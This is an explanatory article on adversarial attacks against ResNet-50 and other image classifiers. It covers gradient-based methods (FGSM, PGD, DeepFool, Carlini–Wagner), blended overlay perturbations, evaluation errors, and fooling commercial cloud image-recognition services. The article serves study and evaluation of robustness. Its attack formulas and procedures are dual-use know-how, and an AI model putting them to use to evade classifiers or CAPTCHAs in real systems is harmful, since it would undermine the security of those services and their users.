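# Adversarial robustness of ResNet-50 and other image classifiers to gradient-based and blended perturbations

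## Image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the meaning of an adversarial perturbation

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "great white shark". The accurate ones are neural networks, and these networks share a weakness. An attacker can alter a picture of a goldfish so that a person still sees the goldfish but the network returns a different label. Such an alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. Some perturbations are faint patterns, only a few brightness levels out of 255, which the attacker computes from the network's gradients (the rates at which its output changes with each pixel). Others are plainly visible, such as a second image, a grid or a field of noise laid over the picture at partial opacity, but people can still easily recognize the original picture. Researchers often test perturbations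 on ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from Microsoft Research.

### From pixels to a label

ResNet-50 normally takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image contains 150,528 numbers. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255. According to the *resnet50* documentation page of PyTorch, a widely used open-source library, the software resizes the picture, cuts out the central 224 × 224 square, rescales every value to between 0 and 1, and then normalises each colour channel by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Papers usually give the size of a perturbation on the 0-to-1 scale, before normalisation. It is easy to get this wrong in code, because normalisation turns a change of 4/255 in the red channel into a change of about 0.07.

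Out of the network come 1,000 numbers, the logits, one for each class. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people usually treat as probabilities. With z(k) for the logit of class k:

p(k) = exp z(k) / Σⱼ exp z(j)

The cross-entropy loss is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network gives the true class y. The loss is near zero when p(y) is near 1 and grows without limit as p(y) approaches zero. The margin is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the other classes, so it is positive when the network classifies the image correctly.

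In an invented example with three classes, an image has logits of 5 for dog (the true class), 3 for wolf and 1 for cat. Softmax gives dog a probability of 0.87, the loss is 0.14 and the margin is 2. Changing the pixels then shifts the logits to 3.9, 4.0 and 1. The probability of dog falls to 0.46, the loss rises to 0.77, the margin becomes −0.1 and the label changes to wolf. The two images are on opposite sides of a decision boundary, the set of images for which two classes tie for the highest logit. Any successful attack on a correctly labelled image must move it across such a boundary.

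Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to lower the loss over a large collection of labelled images. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and change an image's pixels to raise the same loss.

### ImageNet and its labels

The thousand classes come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced ResNet in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They trained their networks on 1.28 million ImageNet images and tested them on a separate validation set of 50,000. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring class matches the official label. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the official label is among the five highest-scoring classes. On unaltered photographs from the validation set, ResNet-50 had a top-5 error of 6.71%, averaging over ten crops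 of each image, which is not far from the 5.1% estimated for a trained person in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

The official labels are unreliable. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), a group at the Czech Technical University in Prague re-annotated the validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images fit more than one label, and 3.8% contain no object from any of the thousand classes. Some of a classifier's recorded errors are therefore labeling errors. Incomplete labels can also distort attack results. If a photograph shows a dog on a sofa and only the dog has an official label, a perturbation that changes the output to "sofa" counts as a successful attack, even though the new label is true.

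### ResNet-50

Kaiming He and colleagues were trying to make deep networks easier to train, having found that adding layers could make a network worse, even on its own training images. On ImageNet, a plain 34-layer network had a top-1 error of 28.54%, against 27.94% for an 18-layer one. In principle, the deeper network could have matched the shallower one if its extra layers had passed their input through unchanged, but training did not produce that solution.

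Their remedy was the residual block. A few layers compute a function F(x), and a shortcut connection adds the block's input back to the result:

y = x + F(x)

If the best thing a block can do is very little, training only has to push F towards zero. With shortcuts in place the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, now well below the 27.88% of its 18-layer counterpart. (What the shortcuts do to robustness is a separate matter from what they do to training.)

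ResNet-50 has 16 such blocks, between a short opening part called the stem and a single output layer.

| Part | What it computes | Size of its output |
|---|---|---|
| Stem | 7 × 7 convolution, then max-pooling | 56 × 56 × 64 |
| Stage 1 | 3 blocks | 56 × 56 × 256 |
| Stage 2 | 4 blocks | 28 × 28 × 512 |
| Stage 3 | 6 blocks | 14 × 14 × 1,024 |
| Stage 4 | 3 blocks | 7 × 7 × 2,048 |
| Output | average pooling, then a linear layer | 1,000 logits |

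A convolution slides a small grid of weights over its input and takes a weighted sum at each position. Each grid produces one output channel. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood. As the table shows, spatial detail decreases and the number of channels increases deeper in the network. Each block uses what He and colleagues call a bottleneck, in which a 1 × 1 convolution cuts the number of channels, a 3 × 3 convolution works on the reduced set, and another 1 × 1 convolution restores the number. In the first block of each stage, the input and output differ in size, so the shortcut applies its own small convolution to make the addition possible. The 50 layers in the name are the three convolutions in each of the 16 blocks, the first convolution and the final linear layer.

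Batch normalisation follows every convolution. During training it rescales each channel using the mean and variance of the current batch of images; afterwards it uses stored constants, so it becomes a fixed multiplication and addition. A ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, except at the end of a block, where the shortcut is added before the ReLU is applied. After the last block, average pooling reduces each of the 2,048 channels to a single number, and a linear layer turns those numbers into logits. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* does not include a softmax in the network. The network has 25,557,032 parameters, about two million of them in the last layer. After training, it is a fixed function built from additions, multiplications and comparisons, and software can compute the gradient of its loss with respect to every pixel in one backward pass.

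An ensemble of residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) still described the design as the default in many studies and the baseline for new architectures. Anyone can download trained weights, so different researchers can attack exactly the same network.

Networks called "ResNet-50" share an architecture but can have different weights. Wightman and colleagues found published top-1 accuracies from 75.2% to 79.5% for this architecture, and reached 80.4% by changing only the training procedure. PyTorch offers two sets of weights, with accuracies of 76.13% and 80.858%. Wightman and colleagues' procedure also includes Mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two images, so their network has already been trained on a kind of blended image before any attack. When two papers report different levels of robustness for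 ResNet-50, the weights are worth checking first. An "undefended ResNet-50" is one trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, with no defense against adversarial perturbations.

### The discovery

Work on vision had tended to assume that if a network labels an image correctly, it will do the same for every image very close to it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that this is false. For an image x and a wrong label l they looked for the smallest change r that would produce that label:

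minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Finding the smallest change that makes a network assign a chosen wrong label l is too hard to solve exactly. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" approximated it with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for label l. It searched for a weighting that kept the change small but still produced the wrong label. AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet network, had labelled a series of photographs correctly but labelled the altered versions "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two brightness levels out of 255. The paper named the altered images adversarial examples.

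Random noise reduces accuracy much less than adversarial changes do, so the direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise until the digits were hardly readable, and accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as strong reduced it to zero.

They also found that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that a perturbation made on one network (the surrogate) can fool another. Examples made for one small digit classifier caused a second, of different width, to mislabel 20.3% of the images, while stronger random noise caused it no errors. Transfer was weaker in the opposite direction, with examples made for the second network causing the first to mislabel only 6.6%.

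The idea was older for simpler classifiers. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces it through 2004 work on evading spam filters and credits Biggio and colleagues with independently finding a gradient-based method in 2013.

### Threat models, norms and budgets

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines adversarial examples as inputs altered by "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) starts with a broader definition that covers any input designed to force an erroneous output. A visible overlay fits the broader definition but may not fit the narrower one. Under both, the attacker acts after training and does not change the model's weights. NIST calls this evasion, as opposed to poisoning, where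 the attacker tampers with the training data or the model.

To make a claim of robustness testable, one has to state a threat model: what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* defines the attacker's goal in terms of C(x′), the label the classifier gives the altered image x′. An untargeted attack succeeds if C(x′) differs from the correct label y, so any of the 999 wrong labels will do. A targeted attack, such as the ostrich experiment, succeeds only if C(x′) = y*, the label the attacker chose beforehand.

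A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only query the network or work on a surrogate. NIST places grey-box attackers, who might know the architecture but not the weights, in between. White-box tests are the most common in this literature because they permit the strongest attacks, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). Another reason for them, which Carlini and colleagues take from cryptography, is that a defender should not count on keeping the method secret.

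What the attacker may change is usually a matter of a norm and a budget. Let δ be the list of 150,528 changes to the pixel values. Two norms are common:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²)

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm a perturbation may have. An L-infinity budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 4 brightness levels. An L2 budget limits the total size of the perturbation but not how it is spread across the image. With an L2 budget of 3, the attacker could turn three black pixels fully white or shift every value in the image by about 2 levels. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 4/255 has an L2 norm of about 6.1, so budgets in different norms can't be compared directly.

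Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded threat models are "highly limited" and match real threats poorly, but defend them as a necessary test. They argue that a classifier which fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones, but that passing the test does not guarantee robustness to changes outside it.

### Three measures of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may apply any perturbation from a stated set to each image. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct labels that become wrong after the attack.

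Suppose a classifier labels 76 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack then changes the label of 57 of those 76.

- Clean accuracy is 76/100 = 76%.
- Robust accuracy, as measured by this attack, is 19/100 = 19%.
- Attack success rate is 57/76 = 75%.

The 24 images misclassified before the attack count against robust accuracy, since the attacker can leave them unchanged, but are excluded from the attack success rate. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers instead count an adversarial example whenever the classifier's label changes, even if its original label was wrong.

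The 19% is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. If a second attack within the same budget fools 10 of the 19 surviving images, the bound drops to 9%, even though the classifier is the same. Finding the true robust accuracy would require checking every allowed image. With a budget of 4/255, each of the 150,528 values in a photograph can take up to nine levels, so a single photograph has as many as 9^150,528 allowed versions, a number with more than 143,000 digits.

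### The two forms of perturbation

A gradient-based perturbation adds a small computed pattern to the image:

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker derives the perturbation δ from the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, uses a single step.

A blended perturbation is a weighted average of the image and an overlay o, which may be another photograph, a pattern or a noise field:

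x′ = (1 − α)x + αo

The weight α is the overlay's opacity, from 0 (no overlay) to 1 (the overlay completely hides the image). The attacker can apply the overlay without gradients or any knowledge of the network.

The blend equals x + α(o − x), which has the form of the first equation with δ = α(o − x). But a white line at 30% opacity changes a black pixel by 76 brightness levels, about nineteen times the 4/255 budget. Even if a classifier gives the same label to every image within 4/255 of a photograph, its label might still change when someone draws the line.

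## Perturbations computed from the network's gradients

An attacker who has ResNet-50's weights can compute how the loss changes with each of the 150,528 pixel values, then shift every value in the direction that increases the loss. The fast gradient sign method does this once and projected gradient descent does it repeatedly, both within a fixed limit on the perturbation's size. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack set no such limit and search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

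### From the loss back to the pixels

A network's loss is the end of a long chain of simple operations on the image. By the chain rule of calculus, the derivative of the whole chain is the product of the derivatives of its links, and backpropagation works out that product starting from the loss. The softmax and the cross-entropy loss together form the first link. Their derivative with respect to the logit of class k is

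∂L/∂z(k) = p(k) − t(k)

where t(k) is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. In the earlier example, where the network gave dog, wolf and cat probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, the derivatives are −0.13, 0.12 and 0.02. The loss therefore rises if the dog logit falls or the wolf logit rises.

The backward pass carries these numbers through the layers in reverse. The final linear layer multiplies them by its weights, which gives one number for each of the 2,048 channels, and average pooling divides each number equally among the 49 positions of its channel. A ReLU passes the gradient on where its input was positive and replaces it with zero elsewhere. Max-pooling sends it to the position that held the largest value, and a convolution spreads it over the values that went into each weighted sum. The gradient follows both branches at a shortcut. The pass ends with g, a list of 150,528 numbers,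 one for each pixel value.

Training needs only the gradients with respect to the weights, so it normally does not compute gradients for the pixels. An attack continues the backward pass to the input and uses the resulting gradient to adjust the image, as described in PyTorch's tutorial on such attacks.

### The fast gradient sign method

For a small change δ, the loss is approximately linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

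Under an L-infinity budget, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the others. The sum is therefore largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(g))

Here, clip sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so the result is still a valid image. Under the approximation, the perturbation before clipping raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

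For an L2 budget, the step is instead ε · g/‖g‖₂, which changes the most influential pixels the most. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses both steps and reports each perturbation's size after clipping, because clipping can make a perturbation smaller than its nominal budget.

FGSM is the right tool when there is only enough computation for one gradient per image, for example when generating many perturbed images or making a first check of an attack's code. It is a poor measure of robustness because the linear approximation is good only close to x, and the gradient may have quite different signs after a full step of size ε.

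### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. It approximates the solution of

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

With a step size α, the procedure is as follows.

1. **Random start.** Draw each value of δ at random between −ε and ε, and clip x + δ to valid pixels.
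2. **Step.** Compute the gradient g at x + δ, then add α · sign(g) to δ.
3. **Projection.** Replace any value of δ above ε with ε, and any value below −ε with −ε.
4. **Clipping.** Replace any pixel of x + δ below 0 with 0, and any above 1 with 1.
5. **Repetition.** Return to the step until the label changes or the steps run out.

PGD is well suited to measuring robustness at a fixed perturbation budget, such as how many images a classifier still labels correctly at 4/255. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the target class and subtracts the gradient step instead of adding it.

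PGD's starting point and step size vary between papers. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) start from the unaltered image and use a step of ε/4 in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. Without a random start, PGD is essentially the older iterative FGSM. Random starts let the attacker try an image several times and keep any success, but they seem to add little. When Doldo and colleagues tested seven defended classifiers of small images, random restarts lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points.

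The step size can matter more. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of classifiers for financial images, uses ten steps of ε/10, starting from the unaltered image. The steps add up to exactly ε, so the projection has no effect, and a pixel value whose gradient changes sign even once cannot change by the full ε.

### FGSM and PGD by hand

Take an invented classifier with three pixel values and two classes, dog and cat. The cat logit is always 0 and the dog logit is

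s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃

so the label is dog whenever s is positive. The image x = (0.60, 0.30, 0.05) shows a dog. Its score s is 0.35, which gives dog a probability of 0.59 and a loss of 0.53. The gradient of the loss is p(dog) − 1 times the weights:

g = −0.41 × (2, −3, 1) = (−0.83, 1.24, −0.41)

With a budget of 0.1, FGSM lowers the first and third values by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. The result is (0.50, 0.40, −0.05), and clipping raises the last value to 0. The score is now 1.0 − 1.2 + 0 = −0.20, so the label is cat and the loss rises to 0.80.

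For PGD, keep the budget at 0.1, set the step size to 0.08, and suppose the random start is δ = (0.05, −0.02, 0.03).

| Stage | Image | Score s | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | (0.60, 0.30, 0.05) | 0.35 | dog |
| Random start | (0.65, 0.28, 0.08) | 0.54 | dog |
| After step 1 | (0.57, 0.36, 0.00) | 0.06 | dog |
| Step 2, before projection | (0.49, 0.44, −0.08) | −0.42 | cat |
| Step 2, after projection | (0.50, 0.40, −0.05) | −0.25 | cat |
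| Step 2, after clipping | (0.50, 0.40, 0.00) | −0.20 | cat |

The first step stays within the budget, so projection and clipping change nothing. The second step exceeds the budget in all three values, and projection moves each one back to 0.1 from its original value.

FGSM and PGD end at the same image here because a linear classifier's gradient has the same signs everywhere. In ResNet-50, the signs change as the image changes, so PGD's extra gradients are worth computing.

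### DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack

DeepFool approximates the smallest L2 change that alters the label. It treats the network as linear around the current image and estimates the distance to the decision boundary with each wrong class k:

d(k) = (z(y) − z(k)) / ‖∇z(y) − ∇z(k)‖₂

The attack moves the image straight to the nearest of these estimated boundaries, recomputes the gradients there, and repeats until the label changes. A small overshoot, usually 2%, puts the image just past the boundary. Each class needs its own backward pass, so implementations usually consider only the ten or so highest-scoring classes.

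One step is enough for the three-input classifier. The distance to the decision boundary is 0.35/√14, or about 0.094, and the perturbation (−0.050, 0.075, −0.025) brings the score to exactly zero. FGSM's perturbation of the same image had an L2 norm of 0.15.

The Carlini–Wagner attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, puts the size of the change and its success into one expression:

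minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(m(x + δ), −κ)

Here m is the margin, which is negative once the label is wrong. The second term decreases with the margin until the margin reaches −κ, then stays constant, so κ sets how confident the misclassification must be. If the constant c is too small, the optimal perturbation leaves the label unchanged, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary, so the attack repeats the optimisation for different values of c. Writing each pixel as (tanh w + 1)/2 and optimising w keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 without clipping.

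This is close to the L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues, but it uses the margin instead of the cross-entropy loss, which helps against very confident networks. When p(y) is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the derivative p(y) − 1 is zero and the cross-entropy loss gives the attacker no direction, which is one form of gradient masking. The margin still has a useful gradient because the logits differ.

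DeepFool is faster for estimating how close images are to a wrong label, but Carlini–Wagner, which takes hundreds or thousands of gradients per image, usually finds smaller changes. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that evaluations should rest on minimum-norm attacks like these because they show accuracy at every budget. If r(x) is the size of the smallest successful perturbation of image x, or 0 if the network already mislabels x, then robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images with r(x) > ε. One run gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget, whereas PGD needs a new run for each budget.

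### Keeping the gradient's magnitude

FGSM changes a pixel with almost no influence on the loss as much as it changes the most influential one. This adds visible noise for little gain, which is a problem for Litman and Hajaj (2026), in *Cleaner Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, who want pictures that people can recognise and automated solvers cannot. Their Precise Gradient Method divides the gradient by its largest absolute value:

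n = g / max|gᵢ|

Used alone, this pattern proved easier to remove with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The filter's success rate was 14.07, against 3.97 for FGSM. Litman and Hajaj therefore add some of the missing noise back:

x′ = x − (ε · n + εₛ · (sign(n) − n))

The step has a minus sign because g here is the gradient of the loss for a target class. Setting εₛ to 0 gives the scaled gradient, and setting it to ε gives a targeted FGSM step.

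On ResNet-50 with randomly chosen targets, the mean L2 distortion was 21.63, compared with 32.88 for FGSM. Part of that reduction follows from the definitions, since an FGSM step has the largest L2 norm possible for its ε. The mean number of iterations also fell, from 3.61 to 2.95. This is more surprising because, under the linear approximation, the sign step should change the loss most at a given ε and so need fewer iterations.

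### Results on an undefended ResNet-50

An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 has essentially no robustness at the usual ImageNet budget, L-infinity 4/255. *RobustBench*, a public benchmark by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists one with a clean accuracy of 76.52% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. The benchmark's standard test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes two variants of PGD. The sample appears to be 5,000 images, because the benchmark's example command for ImageNet uses that number and every accuracy in the corresponding table is a multiple of 0.02%. If so, the network labelled 3,826 images correctly and the attacks changed the label of every one.

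Doldo and colleagues found that PGD, with a budget ε of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255, needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended ResNet-50. Each step is one brightness level, so for a typical image no pixel value had moved by more than three levels out of 255. The true change may have been even smaller, because Doldo and colleagues measure ε on preprocessed images. If their preprocessing of this network included normalisation, three steps come to less than one brightness level.

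*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) chose a budget at which the best untargeted attack left roughly 50% accuracy. For ResNet-50 that budget was 0.0006, or about 0.15 of a brightness level. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so saving the attacked image would round such a change away. An attacker could use it only by passing unrounded numbers directly to the network. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) traces the choice of the L-infinity norm to this limited precision. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a change smaller than the pixel precision should not change the image's true class.

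Targeted attacks need a larger perturbation budget than untargeted ones. In the 2019 evaluation, the corresponding budget was 0.002, over three times as large. The choice of target also matters. Litman and Hajaj attacked ResNet-50 with repeated FGSM steps and needed an average of 1.78 when the target was the network's second-ranked class, but 3.83 when it was a hundred places down the ranking.

A single FGSM step is weaker than PGD. In *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 81.48% on clean images to 17.09% under FGSM and 2.00% under ten steps of PGD, both with ε = 0.1. The paper calls these perturbations minimal, but 0.1 is about 25 brightness levels, more than six times the RobustBench budget. A larger budget cannot raise the true robust accuracy of the same network on the same images,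 so the remaining 2% accuracy must come from a weaker attack than RobustBench's or from different weights or images, and is not evidence of robustness.

Small tests can be much more misleading. *Exploring Secure Machine Learning Through Payload Injection and FGSM Attacks on ResNet-50* (Yadav, Niroula and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy stayed at 53.33% (eight of 15 images) under FGSM, while the network's confidence rose on all 15. Untargeted FGSM raises the loss for the true label, so it should normally have lowered confidence in the eight correct answers. A rise on every image would fit an implementation fault, such as a step with the wrong sign, better than a robust network.

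### Random noise of the same size

To compare FGSM fairly with random noise, one can add +ε or −ε to each pixel value at random. Before clipping, this noise has the same L-infinity and L2 norms as an FGSM step.

Under the linear approximation, FGSM raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁, because every pixel contributes in the same direction. With random signs the contributions largely cancel, so the average change is zero and the typical change is about ε‖g‖₂. The ratio of FGSM's change to this typical change can be as large as the square root of the number of inputs, which is 1.7 for three inputs and 388 for 150,528. If the gradient's values followed a normal distribution, the ratio for ResNet-50 would be about 310. In the three-input example, two of the eight possible sign patterns change the classification from dog to cat, so random noise is a reasonable attack there. For a full-sized photograph, random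 noise has practically no chance of finding the gradient's direction.

Measurements support this. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for robustness to random and worst-case perturbations, includes ordinarily trained networks on Tiny-ImageNet, whose accuracy is at or near zero under attack but far higher under random perturbations. The ResNet-50 that scores 0.00% in Croce and colleagues' table for 4/255 also appears in their table for common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, many of which are far larger than four brightness levels. There it keeps 39.48% accuracy. Neither result measures random noise of 4/255 on ResNet-50, but a network that still labels two in five badly degraded pictures correctly is unlikely to lose much accuracy to noise that people can hardly see.

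Clipping complicates an exact comparison. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) points out that noise scaled to a chosen norm shrinks when it is clipped to valid pixel values, which further weakens an already weak attack. The paper corrects this by calculating the scale that gives the noise the chosen norm after clipping.

### Two errors that spoil the figures

One error is to apply the perturbation budget after normalisation. UvA DL Notebooks' *Tutorial 10* gives the standard deviations for ImageNet's red, green and blue channels as 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. If the attack code normalises the image first and then allows a change of 4/255, the red channel can change by only 4 × 0.229, or about 0.9, brightness levels, and the evaluator wrongly reports robustness to changes of four levels.

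Clipping after normalisation distorts the result in the opposite direction. Normalised red values run from about −2.1 to 2.2, so clipping them to the range 0 to 1 replaces everything darker than the channel's mean with the mean and flattens the highlights. Much of the loss of accuracy would then come from this damage to the image, which occurs even without an attack.

There are two good ways to avoid both problems. The sample code from Croce and colleagues puts normalisation inside the model, so the attack handles only raw pixels, and SecML's *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet* likewise applies its limits before normalisation. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* instead attacks the standardised values with a converted budget. For ImageNet, the conversion divides ε by each channel's standard deviation, so 4/255 becomes 0.068 for red and 0.070 for green and blue. The clipping limits also need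 to be converted.

The other common error is to stop too early. In the worked example, an evaluator who allowed one PGD step would have seen a score of 0.06 and recorded the image as robust, although a second step changed the label. Most vulnerable images change label quickly, often in fewer than ten steps, but Doldo and colleagues report that some need thousands. They follow the usual recommendation of allowing up to 1,000. For all 50,000 validation images, that could require 50 million forward and backward passes, about as many as 39 epochs of ImageNet training.

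Much of this work is unnecessary. An attack can stop as soon as the label changes, but several popular implementations do not check for this. Doldo and colleagues also noticed that PGD with a fixed step often returns to a perturbation it has already tried and then repeats the same cycle. Stopping at that point left the measured accuracy unchanged and cut the number of steps by about 90% for four of five defended ImageNet classifiers.

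Even with 1,000 steps, PGD gives only an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy. For four of the five classifiers, the result was within one percentage point of the RobustBench figure. For the fifth, a combination of two networks called MixedNUTS, accuracy under PGD was 67.52%, while RobustBench lists 58.50%.

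## Blended perturbations: definition, kinds and borderline cases

A blended perturbation usually changes an image far more than PGD can with a limit of 4/255. The original label may no longer be right after such a large change, so an evaluator has to check the label as well as the network's prediction.

### The size of a blend

A blend (1 − α)x + αo changes the image x by α(o − x), so the change at each pixel depends on how much the overlay o differs from the image there. Some papers give opacity on a scale of 0 to 255. At an opacity of 64/255, or about 25%, a black overlay changes a pixel value of 200 to about 150, and a white overlay changes it to about 214.

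| Overlay value | Blended value | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 149.8 | −50.2 |
| 128 (mid-grey) | 181.9 | −18.1 |
| 200 | 200.0 | 0 |
| 255 (white) | 213.8 | +13.8 |

The black overlay changes this pixel by about 50 levels, whereas the usual L-infinity budget allows 4. It would change a pixel of value 10 by only 2.5. Over a whole image, ‖δ‖∞ can't exceed α, and it reaches α only where a black overlay covers a white pixel or the reverse. An opacity of 4/255 would therefore keep every blend within the usual budget, but at that opacity (1.6%) most overlays would be very hard to see. The L2 norm is also large. On a uniform image of value 200, it is about 76 for the black overlay at 64/255, or about 25 times a budget of 3.

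In ResNet-50, normalisation, the first convolution and its batch normalisation only add and multiply by fixed numbers, so their output for x′ is exactly the weighted average of their outputs for x and o. This no longer holds after the first ReLU. At 25% opacity, the response before the ReLU is three quarters the picture's and one quarter the overlay's, but a quarter of a strong response can exceed three quarters of a weak one. A high-contrast grid over a hazy photograph may therefore dominate the early features even at low opacity.

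### Photographs, patterns, watermarks and noise

Overlaying a second photograph on the whole image adds the shapes and textures of another object, which often belongs to one of the network's thousand classes. If the network then outputs that object's class, the label correctly describes something in the picture.

Regular patterns, such as stripes or the geometric masks that researchers have tried on ResNet-50, usually do not depict anything with a label of its own. The attacker can draw a pattern once and use it on every picture. Thin lines leave many pixels unchanged, which helps people recognise what is between them.

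A watermark covers only part of the image. The formula then needs a mask m, equal to 1 under the mark and 0 elsewhere, with the multiplication done pixel by pixel:

x′ = x + αm(o − x)

Opacity alone is a poor measure of how much such a blend obscures the object, because position also matters. A logo at 50% opacity may miss the object if it is in the corner of the image, but if placed across a dog's face, it covers the features that distinguish one breed from another.

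When the overlay is noise, blending moves every pixel towards a random value. Unlike adding noise, it also multiplies the original image's contrast by 1 − α. A blend of two valid images is always a valid image, so it needs no clipping. Salt-and-pepper noise, which replaces scattered pixels with black or white, fits the masked formula with an opacity of 1.

When an overlay is combined with a gradient-based perturbation, it is hard to tell which of the two caused the errors. Khan, Ullah and colleagues (2023), in *Alpha Fusion Adversarial Attack Analysis Using Deep Learning*, blended noise images into CT scans to fool COVID-19 classifiers, including a ResNet-50. The accuracy of one of their other networks fell from 93% to 58% at opacity 0.1, 41% at 0.2 and 22% at 0.3. They combined the blend with FGSM, and the last figure suggests that FGSM caused much of the drop. The data set has only two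 classes, with 349 COVID scans and 463 others, so a network guessing at random would be right about half the time, and one that gave every scan the same label would be right on roughly 43% or 57% of them. Accuracy can fall to 22% only if the perturbation pushes scans of both classes across the boundary, in opposite directions. FGSM is designed to do this, while a fixed overlay would do it only by chance.

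### Image fusion against cloud classifiers

Overlays are most appealing when the attacker can't inspect the network. Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, cite an earlier black-box attack that needed an average of 104,342 queries to the classifier. Their own "image fusion" attack blends a photograph with a finely detailed background image. They tested it on the image-recognition services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, using 100 cat pictures from the ImageNet validation set, and counted a success whenever the top label was not "cat". The best success rates were 98% for Amazon, Google and Clarifai and 100% for Microsoft.

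These numbers are less impressive than they look because Goodman and Wei's α is the weight of the original photograph, the reverse of the convention used here. They report success near 100% when α is between 0.1 and 0.2, which is an overlay opacity of 0.8 to 0.9, so the picture is mostly background. They also take the first-layer features of VGG19, another ImageNet network, for a fused image with α = 0.2 as evidence that the background has damaged the cat's features. But the first convolution is linear, so four fifths of its response would come from the background whatever the network had learned.

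The baseline is also a problem, because Microsoft's service labelled only 58 of the 100 unmodified cat pictures correctly, while the other three services recognised at least 97. If all 100 pictures count towards the "escape rate", as Goodman and Wei's description implies, Microsoft's rate was already 42% before any blending.

Goodman and Wei could not retrain the commercial systems, so they tested defences on their own VGG19 with four classes: tench, goldfish, white shark and cat. Training on transformed images and filtering the input raised accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise from 50% to 95%, but only from 25% to 40% under image fusion. With four equally common classes, guessing would achieve 25%. The experiment doesn't show whether the network had lost nearly all trace of the original photograph or the background was so strong that little of the photograph was left to find. The services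 they attacked are also now seven years old, so the study is best read as an early demonstration that attackers can try overlays with little effort.

### When the original label stops being right

Blending a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog at α = 0.5 gives (x + o)/2, which is the same image whichever photograph is called the overlay. If a classifier labels this image "dog", an evaluator who started from the cat would count a successful attack, while one who started from the dog would count a correct classification. Above 0.5, the overlay has the larger weight, and the original label becomes harder to defend.

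A budget of 4/255 mostly avoids this difficulty, because changing pixel values by up to four levels almost never turns a picture of one thing into a picture of another. Blends have no comparable safeguard. Mixup avoids the problem in training by mixing the two labels in the same proportion as the images, but this isn't possible in a test that counts only one label as correct.

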